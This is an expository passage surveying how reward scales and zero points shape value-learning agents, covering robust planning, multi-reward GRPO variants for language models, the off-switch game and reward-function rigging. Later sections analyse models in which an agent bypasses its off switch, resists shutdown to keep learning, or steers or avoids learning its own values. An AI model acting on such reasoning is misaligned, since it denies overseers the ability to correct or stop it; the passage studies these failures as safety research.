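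Suppose action A is worth 5 on candidate 1 and 1 on candidate 2, while B is worth 2 and 3. The lowest values are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the planner chooses B. If we add 10 to both of candidate 2's values, the lowest values become 5 and 2, and it chooses A. Measuring values relative to one of the actions doesn't help, because that action then wins. If A is the reference, A scores 0 and B scores −3 at worst. If B is the reference, B scores 0 and A scores −2 at worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reference action always wins unless another action is better on every candidate.

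They compared three reference points:

- The robot's initial state. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.
- The average features of the routes it took on the training maps, such as how much dirt and grass it crossed. The robot then tries to reproduce familiar routes.
- A measure of the total reward available on each candidate. The score of a route then becomes the logarithm of the probability that a noisy planner following that candidate would take it.

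The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a familiar route was usually possible. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Taking the minimum separately at every step was also much more robust than taking it once for the whole route. With a single minimum, one sampled candidate has to assign a low value to every kind of terrain, whereas a minimum at each step can use one candidate's low value for lava and another's for grass. The drawback is that the robot may plan for a combination of values that no candidate contains.

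In tests where the robot could recognize each terrain directly, it reliably avoided lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, which could mistake lava for a target. The robot's caution will also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

The planner uses credences only to decide which candidates enter the sample. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tried samples of 10 and 100 candidates. A candidate with 1% credence has about a 10% chance of appearing in the smaller sample and a 63% chance of appearing in the larger one, so the sample size works as a rough credence threshold. The best planner in these tests instead took the average reward and subtracted its variance across candidates. Multiplying the variance by 100 made this planner perform worse.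 The effect of the variance penalty depends even on the unit the candidates share, because doubling every reward doubles the average but quadruples the variance.

### Regret removes the zero points but not the scales

Another way to guard against a bad result is to minimize the largest regret. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy's regret on a candidate as the value of the best policy on that candidate minus the policy's own value. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret on any candidate is smallest. They consider worst-case planning too conservative, because it penalizes a policy for a low reward even when no other policy could have done better.

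Adding a constant to a candidate changes every policy's value, including the best one's, by the same amount, so regret requires no reference point. It still requires scales, as the same two actions show. In the table, the worst-case planner's reference point is doing nothing, which is worth 0 on both candidates.

| Rule | Original scales | Candidate 2 multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, equal credences | A (3 against 2.5) | B (16 against 7.5) |
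| Highest worst case | B (2 against 1) | A (5 against 2) |
| Smallest maximum regret | A (2 against 3) | B (3 against 20) |

Scaling up candidate 2 moves the averaging agent and the regret-minimizing agent towards B, the action that scores highest on candidate 2. It moves the worst-case planner away from B, because both actions now score so high on candidate 2 that only candidate 1 can determine the minimum. If both actions scored worse than doing nothing on candidate 2, a large enough scale would instead move the planner towards B, because candidate 2 would determine the minimum. A designer who scales up a candidate to make the agent more careful about it can therefore make the agent less careful about it.

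Maximum regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agent gains another action, worth −10 on candidate 1 and 4.5 on candidate 2 on the original scales. It would never take this action, but adding it raises A's largest regret from 2 to 3.5 while B's stays at 3, so the agent switches from A to B.

Regan and Boutilier get their set of candidates by asking a user whether a particular reward is above some number. They suggest asking this as a choice between an outcome and a gamble. If the gamble is always between the best and worst outcomes, this method scales the candidates by the range rule.

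In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) propose an agent that learns from demonstrations and balances a policy's average value over all candidates against its average value over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. A designer might want a self-driving car to give the second average more weight than a vacuum cleaner does. This method restores a role for credence, since a candidate with 1% credence can make up at most a fifth of the worst 5%. But it does not limit the candidate's stakes. They also offer a version that, like regret, removes the zero points, but does so by measuring each policy against what the demonstrator actually did.

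### Learning the exchange rate from comparisons

Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (MORAL; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines a normalization rule with questions to a person. It starts with demonstrations by several experts who may have different priorities. For each expert, it learns a reward function and a policy that imitates the expert. It then divides each reward function by the absolute value of the total reward that the corresponding policy earns, so that each policy earns a total of 1 or −1 on its own reward function.

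The program learns the weights for adding these rewards by showing a person pairs of the agent's runs and asking which is better. The person's answers can correct for poor scales, but Peschl and colleagues explain that the program still normalizes the rewards because it uses a Bradley-Terry model, in which large differences in reward imply near certainty about the answer. If one reward has very large values, a single answer can rule out most of the possible weights.

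Dividing by total reward makes the scale depend on the zero point. If an expert earns 10 in a run of 50 steps, adding 1 to the reward for each step raises the total to 60 and makes the normalized differences six times smaller. The scale becomes huge when an expert's total is close to zero. The learned weights can compensate for this, though learning them may take more answers.

In one test, the agent moved around a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward covered only the extinguisher, and a second reward, learned from demonstrations, covered helping the people. The simulated judge always preferred saving more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. Another agent, which used Christiano and colleagues' method to learn one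 reward from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps there. The comparison between the two agents is uneven because the second had neither the hand-written reward nor the demonstrations.

The experts' rewards also limit what behavior the learned weights can produce. When two experts both avoided breaking vases, a judge who always preferred more breakage could not teach the agent to break them, because the weights could not be negative. But the method replaces an arbitrary exchange rate between the experts' aims with a single judge's, so it suits a group only if its members accept that judge.

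### Training a language model on several rewards

Developers of language models often combine rewards for correct answers, proper formatting, short responses and safety. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the training program does the following:

1. It has the model write a group of answers, often between 4 and 16.
2. It scores every answer on each reward and adds up the scores.
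3. It subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If Rⱼ is the total for answer j, its advantage is

**Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean R) / sd R**

The division removes the scale of the total but not the relative scales of the rewards within it. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the reward with the larger spread.

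Their remedy is to standardize each reward within the group before adding:

**Aⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − mean rᵢ) / sd rᵢ**

where rᵢⱼ is the score of answer j on reward i. Both correlations in the example become 0.71. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it no longer makes any difference.

The two formulas can rank answers very differently. Suppose correctness runs from −3 to 3, format is either 0 or 1, and the model writes four answers:

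| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage with each reward standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1.20 | −0.30 |

GRPO discourages both properly formatted answers. With standardized rewards, the third answer ranks highest, although the first is far more correct. Which ranking is better depends on how much the developer cares about format, which neither formula can determine.

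Ichihara and colleagues tested their method on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more between answers. Training a small Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. With standardized rewards, readability rose slightly to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model judging overall quality rated the standardized model's translations above the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO model. The gap was smaller for Sarashina, a Japanese model, at 76.8% with standardized rewards and 66.0% with GRPO.

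Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reached nearly the same formula from a different problem. Suppose the model writes two answers, there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and one answer earns neither. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better one earns one reward or both, so training reinforces earning both no more strongly than earning one. GDPO standardizes each reward before adding them up, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer earns both. It then standardizes the sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

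Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, five times with each method. GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never produced the correct format. In another test, which rewarded solving mathematical problems and staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO solved 29.4% of the problems from a hard competition, compared with 23.1% for GRPO. GDPO exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of answers and GRPO in 10.8%.

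Other developers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train one that improves prompts for image generators.

### A variance rule for each prompt

MO-GRPO and GDPO both compute a reward's spread from the answers to a single prompt. In the philosophers' terms, this first step is a narrow variance rule whose option set is the handful of answers the model happened to write. It erases differences in stakes between prompts. Safety scores of 0.98 and 0.99 for two answers standardize to −0.71 and 0.71, just as scores of 0 and 1 would. GDPO's step over the batch does not restore the difference, because it divides the sums for all prompts by the same number.

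Rare failures also get a great deal of weight. If 8 of 16 answers break a formatting rule, each of those 8 scores about −0.97 on that reward. If only one breaks it, that answer scores −3.75. This may be useful in training, where a rare mistake deserves attention, but it has the same cause as the heavy weight the variance rule gives to moral theories under which only one option in a million is wrong.

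Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, address a related problem in training a model to answer medical questions. Each reward's mean and standard deviation change as the model learns, especially early in training, so one standardized unit corresponds to a changing amount of the original reward. In their method, called reference-frozen normalization, they have the starting model answer a set of questions before training, measure each reward's mean and standard deviation, and use those numbers throughout. This resembles a broad rule with a fixed prior, and it keeps the exchange rates between rewards from changing with the model's behaviour.

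The frozen mean and standard deviation reflect only what the starting model did. Suppose 1% of its answers contain a table and a reward gives 1 for a table and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, so an answer with a table scores nearly 10 standard deviations above the mean, even after the model has learned to produce tables all the time. Xu and colleagues limit standardized scores to a range such as −5 to 5, which reduces the problem, but the choice of limit then affects how the rewards trade off against each other.

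### Equal spread without equal influence

Even when two rewards have the same spread, the model may first pursue the one that is easier to improve. In the mathematics test of Liu and colleagues, models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger model exceeded the length limit. Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. Accuracy on the competition problems then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

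Xu and colleagues tried a program that kept adjusting the weights so that every reward contributed equally to the total. This caused a cycle in which the model quickly learned formatting, the program cut the weight on formatting, the model lost the skill, and the program raised the weight again. Some abilities collapsed. A different scheme gave more weight to rewards that were far below target or on which the model did badly, and less to rewards that duplicated others. On 100 difficult medical cases, doctors found 9 severe errors in answers from the model trained with this scheme and 21 in answers from the model trained with equal contributions. Both versions used frozen statistics, so the difference is evidence about the weighting rather than the freezing.

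Standardizing treats every listed reward as a separate aim, so a developer who splits one aim into two similar checks doubles its weight without meaning to. Suppose two of three rewards always agree and the third is independent of them. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.89 with the shared aim and 0.45 with the third reward.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) replaces the covariances in GRPO's denominator with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and leaves the totals in the numerator unchanged. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of rewards, including each reward with itself. In the paper's example with three rewards, the variance of one reward makes up 91.1% of that sum. On four programming tests, a model with 7 billion parameters solved an average of 51.5% of problems with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

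Correlation-Normalized GRPO keeps the relative weights that the developers chose by hand, such as 0.60 for passing all the tests and 0.05 for valid syntax. Despite its name, it does not equalize the rewards. All answers to a prompt share a denominator, so their ranking is the same as under GRPO, and a reward with a large spread still dominates that ranking. The new denominator changes only how strongly the model learns from one prompt compared with another. The method's good results suggest that deliberate weights can be better than equal spreads when developers know what they want.

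Adding standardized rewards also lets a very good score on one make up for a failure on another. An answer that scores 2 on helpfulness and −2 on safety has the same sum as an answer that is average on both. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average of the M standardized scores zᵢ with a "soft minimum":

**A = −(1/k) × ln[(1/M) × Σᵢ e^(−k·zᵢ)]**

When k is close to zero, the result is close to the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score. With k = 1, the uneven answer scores about −1.3 and the average one scores 0. The method is a less extreme version of worst-case planning that uses the model's average answer to the same prompt as its reference point.

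Montero and colleagues trained models on 5 to 17 medical criteria at once and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum reached an average score of 0.254 at its best point in training, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. By the end of training, the soft minimum had fallen to 0.217 and GDPO to 0.042. At 3 billion parameters, the best scores were almost equal, at 0.180 and 0.178. Final accuracies on tool use were also similar, though the models learned the required format sooner.

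A rule that gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring criterion will also give extra weight to a faulty one. When Montero and colleagues made one criterion random half the time, that criterion received 1.2 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 2.1 times under the strict minimum.

### Several known aims or one unknown aim

The methods for language models mostly solve a different problem from the value learner's. The developers of a translation model, for example, know they want translations to be both accurate and readable, so the weights on those two rewards represent priorities rather than credences. They can also inspect the translations, or ask an outside judge, and change the weights if the results are bad. A value learner instead has several guesses about a single aim. If candidate 1 is right, satisfying candidate 2 may be worth nothing, and nobody can score the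 agent's results without already knowing which candidate is right.

Christiano and colleagues' ensemble and the agents that plan for the worst reward or the largest regret are closer to the value learner's situation. But their candidate rewards come from the same data or the same short list of features, so equal spreads or a common reference point are easier to defend for them than for total and average utilitarianism, which have no such common origin.

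The algebra is the same whether a weight is a priority or a credence. In both cases, standardizing removes the advantage of a large spread only relative to the options in the sample. The warning about duplicates applies less strongly to a value learner, which should split a candidate's credence when it splits the candidate in two. Easy rewards are a problem mainly for systems that learn gradually, because an agent that could find the best action at once would be guided by the weights alone.

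Rules that protect the lowest score need the most care. If an answer must be both safe and correct, it makes sense for a failure on either criterion to weigh heavily. But when the candidates are rival guesses about human values, the same rule gives an unlikely candidate something close to a veto. For example, if an agent uses the soft minimum with k = 1 and weights the terms by credence, an action that is average on candidates with 99% of the credence and ten standard deviations below average on a candidate with 1% scores −5.4, compared with −0.1 under a plain weighted average.

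## How do the scales affect whether the agent asks, defers or steers what it learns?

An agent can often learn more about what people value before it acts, but learning usually takes time or other resources. The agent uses its scales to decide whether the information is worth those resources, so the scales affect what it learns as well as what it does.

Take the drone that does not know whether to deliver a sandwich to someone's workplace or her home, and suppose it now gives the two candidates equal credence. A correct delivery is worth 1 on the workplace candidate and k on the home candidate, and a wrong delivery is worth 0 on both. The drone can phone first, which reveals the right candidate but reduces all values by a share δ, because the sandwich goes stale. Without phoning, the drone backs the candidate with the larger stakes and scores max(1, k)/2. If it phones, it scores (1 − δ)(1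 + k)/2. It therefore phones only if

**min(1, k) / (1 + k) > δ**

Suppose δ is 5%. If k is 1, phoning scores 0.95 and guessing scores 0.5, so the drone phones. If k is 100, phoning scores about 48 and flying straight to her home scores 50, so it doesn't phone. It phones only when k is between 1/19 and 19.

The left side of the formula is the smaller candidate's share of the total stakes. Credence and scale affect it only through their product, so a drone with even credences and a k of 100 is about as unwilling to phone as one with equal scales that is 99% sure the sandwich should go to her home.

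With equal credences, the drone is most willing to phone when k is 1, and would then give up almost half of all value to learn the answer. Rules that equalize the candidates' stakes therefore encourage asking. This is wasteful if much more really is at stake on one candidate, but the waste is small when a call uses up little value. An unnecessary call loses at most 5% of the value, while a drone that wrongly sets k at 100 when it should be 1 loses nearly half of what it could have achieved.

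### Letting a person intervene

People can also correct an agent by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is unsure of the value U of some action to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. If the human presses it exactly when U is negative, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

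**min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}**

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is what it would lose by acting regardless. The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected value.

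Suppose an action gains 1 under one candidate and loses k under another, and the two are equally likely. Waiting for the human's decision then gains min(1, k)/2, the same as the drone would gain from a free phone call. When k is far from 1, this gain is small compared with the total stakes, so a small chance of human error can outweigh it. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes, the robot waits only if e is below min(1, k)/(1 + k). With an error rate of 5%, it waits if k is 1, switches itself off if k is 100, and bypasses the off switch and acts if k is 1/100. The danger is therefore greatest when the candidate under which the robot's plan does well has the large scale.

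Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of choice, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If her consistency β stays fixed, multiplying all utilities by the same number can change the robot's choice. When β is 1 and k is 1/100, acting at once has an expected utility of 0.495 and waiting about 0.36, so the robot acts. If we multiply both candidates by 100 and leave β unchanged, acting has an expected utility of 49.5 and waiting about 49.9, so the robot waits, because the larger utilities make the human more reliable in the model.

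A robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also find that a robot that overestimates its uncertainty becomes less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between a robot too certain to let an irrational human stop it and one too uncertain to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

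### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty to keep an agent under control. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

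Arbital's example has three equally likely candidates. The agent has begun to pursue the first when it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It infers that the first candidate is wrong and assigns 50% credence to each of the other two. It also believes that people would pursue the right candidate fairly well if left to themselves.

Suppose the agent can achieve 1 on either remaining candidate, but only by achieving 0 on the other, and that people would achieve 0.7 on the right one. Backing one candidate scores 0.5 and shutting down scores 0.7. But the agent would score almost 1 if it avoided being shut down, studied people until it knew which candidate was right, and then pursued that one, so it resists being shut down.

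A lopsided scale can make the agent resist shutdown even if it has no chance to learn more. If the best results are worth 1 on one candidate and k on the other, shutting down scores 0.7 × (1 + k)/2, and backing the candidate with the more valuable best result scores max(1, k)/2. This is the same decision the drone faced, with a δ of 30%, so the agent accepts shutdown only if k is between 3/7 and 7/3.

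Arbital argues that the original idea can't be saved by making the agent believe that it cannot learn about values by watching people. The agent defers only because it expects people to behave differently depending on which candidate utility function is right, and that difference would make their behaviour evidence about values. If it didn't expect this difference, it would have no reason to prefer their decisions to its own.

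Once the agent has learned all it can, it acts as if it had one fixed utility function, the sum of the candidates weighted by its final credences. That sum depends on the candidates' scales, so the scales help determine what the agent pursues when it no longer defers. An unlikely candidate with large enough stakes can still dominate its choices.

Arbital accepts that the problem would disappear if designers could specify candidates and rules of evidence that reliably led the agent to the right values, since people would then not need to correct it. The designers would also need acceptable scales, unless the evidence eliminated every wrong candidate. The objection is a convincing argument against treating uncertainty as a permanent safeguard. But uncertainty can still give an agent a reason to defer while people's decisions are its best source of information, if the scales are not too lopsided.

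### Steering towards the bigger numbers

The drone's phone call reveals which candidate is right but does not change the answer, whereas some agents can influence it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent the child asks first. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can score at most 10 on the banker's reward function and 1 on the doctor's, so a child who maximizes expected reward asks the mother first.

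Adding 20 to all the doctor's rewards would not change how that function ranks any outcomes, but its best score would rise to 21 and the child would ask the father. Multiplying the doctor's rewards by 11 would have the same effect. Zero points usually drop out of the comparison between actions, but they matter here because the credences depend on the action. If pᵢ(x) is the credence in candidate i that the agent will have after action x, the score of x is

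**V(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) × [aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ]**

The sum of the terms pᵢ(x) × bᵢ now differs between actions, so the agent favours actions that make candidates with large constants more probable.

The child will even accept a lower reward to steer what it learns. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 on both reward functions, asking her still scores 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. The child therefore asks the mother, although this is worse on both functions than asking the father.

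An agent can also steer by refusing to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent with 50% credence that it should value cakes and 50% that it should value deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths. It has worked out that the answer will be "cake" if it asks, but its credences will change only if it does ask. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If a cake were worth more than 1.5, the agent would ask.

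Normalization can weaken the incentive to steer. Under the range rule, with every candidate's worst option set at 0, the child no longer cares which parent to ask, but only if the child can achieve the best option on each candidate. The variance rule leaves an incentive even when those options are achievable. If the agent sets each theory's mean at 0 and standard deviation at 1, the best of six options scores 0.45 on the Top-Heavy theory, where only one option is terrible, and 2.24 on the Bottom-Heavy theory, where only one is wonderful. The agent would therefore rather come to believe the Bottom-Heavy theory.

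### Removing the incentive to steer

Armstrong's first condition, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that, whatever the agent does, its expected future credence in each candidate utility function equals its present credence. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fact has this property. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" should already believe that cake is the right answer, so it gains nothing by not asking.

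It is not enough that asking leaves the agent's expected credence in each candidate unchanged. Suppose there are two candidates, each valuing a different thing, and the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other. It does not yet know which is easier to make, and it expects to be told that the candidate valuing the harder one is right. Its expected credence in each candidate is 50% whether or not it asks. But if it asks, it will make one of the harder thing, worth 1, and if it doesn't, it will make three of the easier thing, worth 1.5 in expectation. Armstrong therefore requires the expected credences to stay the same given any fact, including which thing is easier. He suggests that normalizing the initial credences might achieve this, but he doubts that it can be done in general and worries about extreme values.

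Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the candidates weighted by their final credences. They call it "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world outside the agent's control determine which reward function is right, and the agent only discovers those facts. Suppose a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals such a fact. If each parent is equally and independently likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but the child can still influence the answer by choosing whom to ask.

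In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward for losing instead. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another policy on every candidate. For any riggable process, some other set of candidates would make the agent choose such a policy, even with the rest of the process unchanged. The example of the child who accepts a loss to ask the mother shows that these candidates need not be exotic.

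A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the right reward function in terms of what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent could maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained.

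Armstrong and colleagues tested this method in a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every step reduced the reward by 0.1. They defined the right career as the one the mother would name. The table gives each agent's reward by that standard after learning what it considers its best policy.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's reward | Reward with the default-policy definition |
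|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent knows what its parents would say and avoids hearing it. It calculates that taking the money without asking is worth 4.9. If the money had been worth only 1, taking it without asking would have been worth 0.4 and asking the father 0.7, so the agent would have asked and then taken the stethoscope. With more equal numbers, it would therefore have chosen the right career, but it would still have wasted two steps on a question whose answer it knew.

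The default-policy method makes the designer do more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designer may also have to define "asking" and "parent" exactly.

In the 2015 paper, Armstrong describes another remedy, which cancels the incentive with constants. When the agent changes utility functions, the program adds the value the agent expected under the old function and subtracts the value it expects under the new one. If a would-be banker who expects 10 becomes a doctor who expects 1, the program adds 9, so the agent neither gains nor loses from the change. This works on any scale, because multiplying the new function by 100 also multiplies the amount subtracted by 100.

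The drawback is that the agent also becomes indifferent to useful learning. A drone built this way would not phone if calling had even a slight downside. Armstrong adds that such an agent would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. He suggests adding a separate preference for learning, which would bring back some incentive to steer but would let designers estimate how strong that incentive is.

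### Is it always worth learning one's values?

London and Mohseni prove that reflecting on one's values has a positive expected value under certain conditions. They model reflection as dividing an option into more specific versions. Suppose someone values volunteering at 5 and her best alternative at 4. She expects that reflection will lead her to distinguish two kinds of volunteering, one worth 7 and the other 3, but she doesn't yet know which is which. If she signs up without reflecting, she is equally likely to get either kind, for an average of 5, whereas reflecting first lets her choose the one worth 7.

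The theorem requires that reflection be free, that its outcome be uncertain, and that the value a person now gives an option equal the value she expects to give it after reflection. The last requirement has a role similar to that of Armstrong's conditions, because it excludes someone who knows which way reflection will move her values.

London and Mohseni show that if each round of reflection has a fixed cost and later rounds bring less, the best policy is to continue until the expected gain from another round falls below its cost. An agent with several candidates needs their scales to compare the gain with the cost. In the volunteering example, suppose reflection gains 2 according to one candidate and costs 0.5 according to another with equal credence. Reflection is worthwhile if the two scales are equal, but not if the agent divides the first candidate's values by ten, which reduces the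 gain to 0.2.

Their suggestion that reflection can make weights unnecessary has a weaker guarantee. They prove only that an agent with two conflicting values has some chance of finding an option that is best on both, assuming the agent already considers such an option possible.

Information about which theory is right can also affect the average in surprising ways. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) imagines Rita, who can either take a gamble with an equal chance of 96 or 0, or keep 32. She gives equal credence to expected utility theory and to a risk-averse theory that squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. The first theory values the gamble at 48, and the second values it at 0.5² × 96 = 24.

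Rita can first ask an oracle, for free, which theory is right and then do what that theory recommends. Asking is worth only 40 under expected utility theory, because she might end up passing, and 22 under the risk-averse theory. Both theories therefore rank asking below the gamble, as does any average of the two.

Russell solves this by judging each theory's part of the plan only in the case where that theory is right. Asking is then worth 48 if expected utility theory is right and 32 if the risk-averse theory is right, for an average of 40. The gamble averages 36 and passing averages 32, so Rita should ask. Dewey's formula for value learners avoids the same mistake by using the credences the agent would have at the end of each history.

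Russell also proves that if partial information about which theory is right is always worth having, the agent must rank its options by a sum with one term for each theory. The sum fixes how large a gain on one theory makes up for a given loss on another, but the proof does not determine how large that gain must be.

Always valuing information about theories can conflict with always valuing information about facts. In another of Russell's examples, Rico has two theories like Rita's and can keep 23 or take a gamble that depends on two coins. If expected utility theory is right, the gamble yields 23 however the coins land. If the risk-averse theory is right, the gamble yields 32 when the first coin lands tails. When the first coin lands heads, it yields 96 or 0, depending on the second.

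Before either toss, the gamble is worth 22 under the risk-averse theory, so Rico should decline it. Once he has seen the first coin, the gamble is worth 24 if the coin landed heads and 32 if tails, so he should accept either way. Rico can therefore predict that seeing the coin will lead him to take a gamble he should now decline, and he does better not to look.

Russell finds this conflict puzzling and does not decide which kind of information should take priority. It arises only if the agent gives some credence to a theory that is risk-averse about utility itself. Candidates that meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions are not risk-averse in this sense, so an agent unsure only among such candidates can consistently value both kinds of information.
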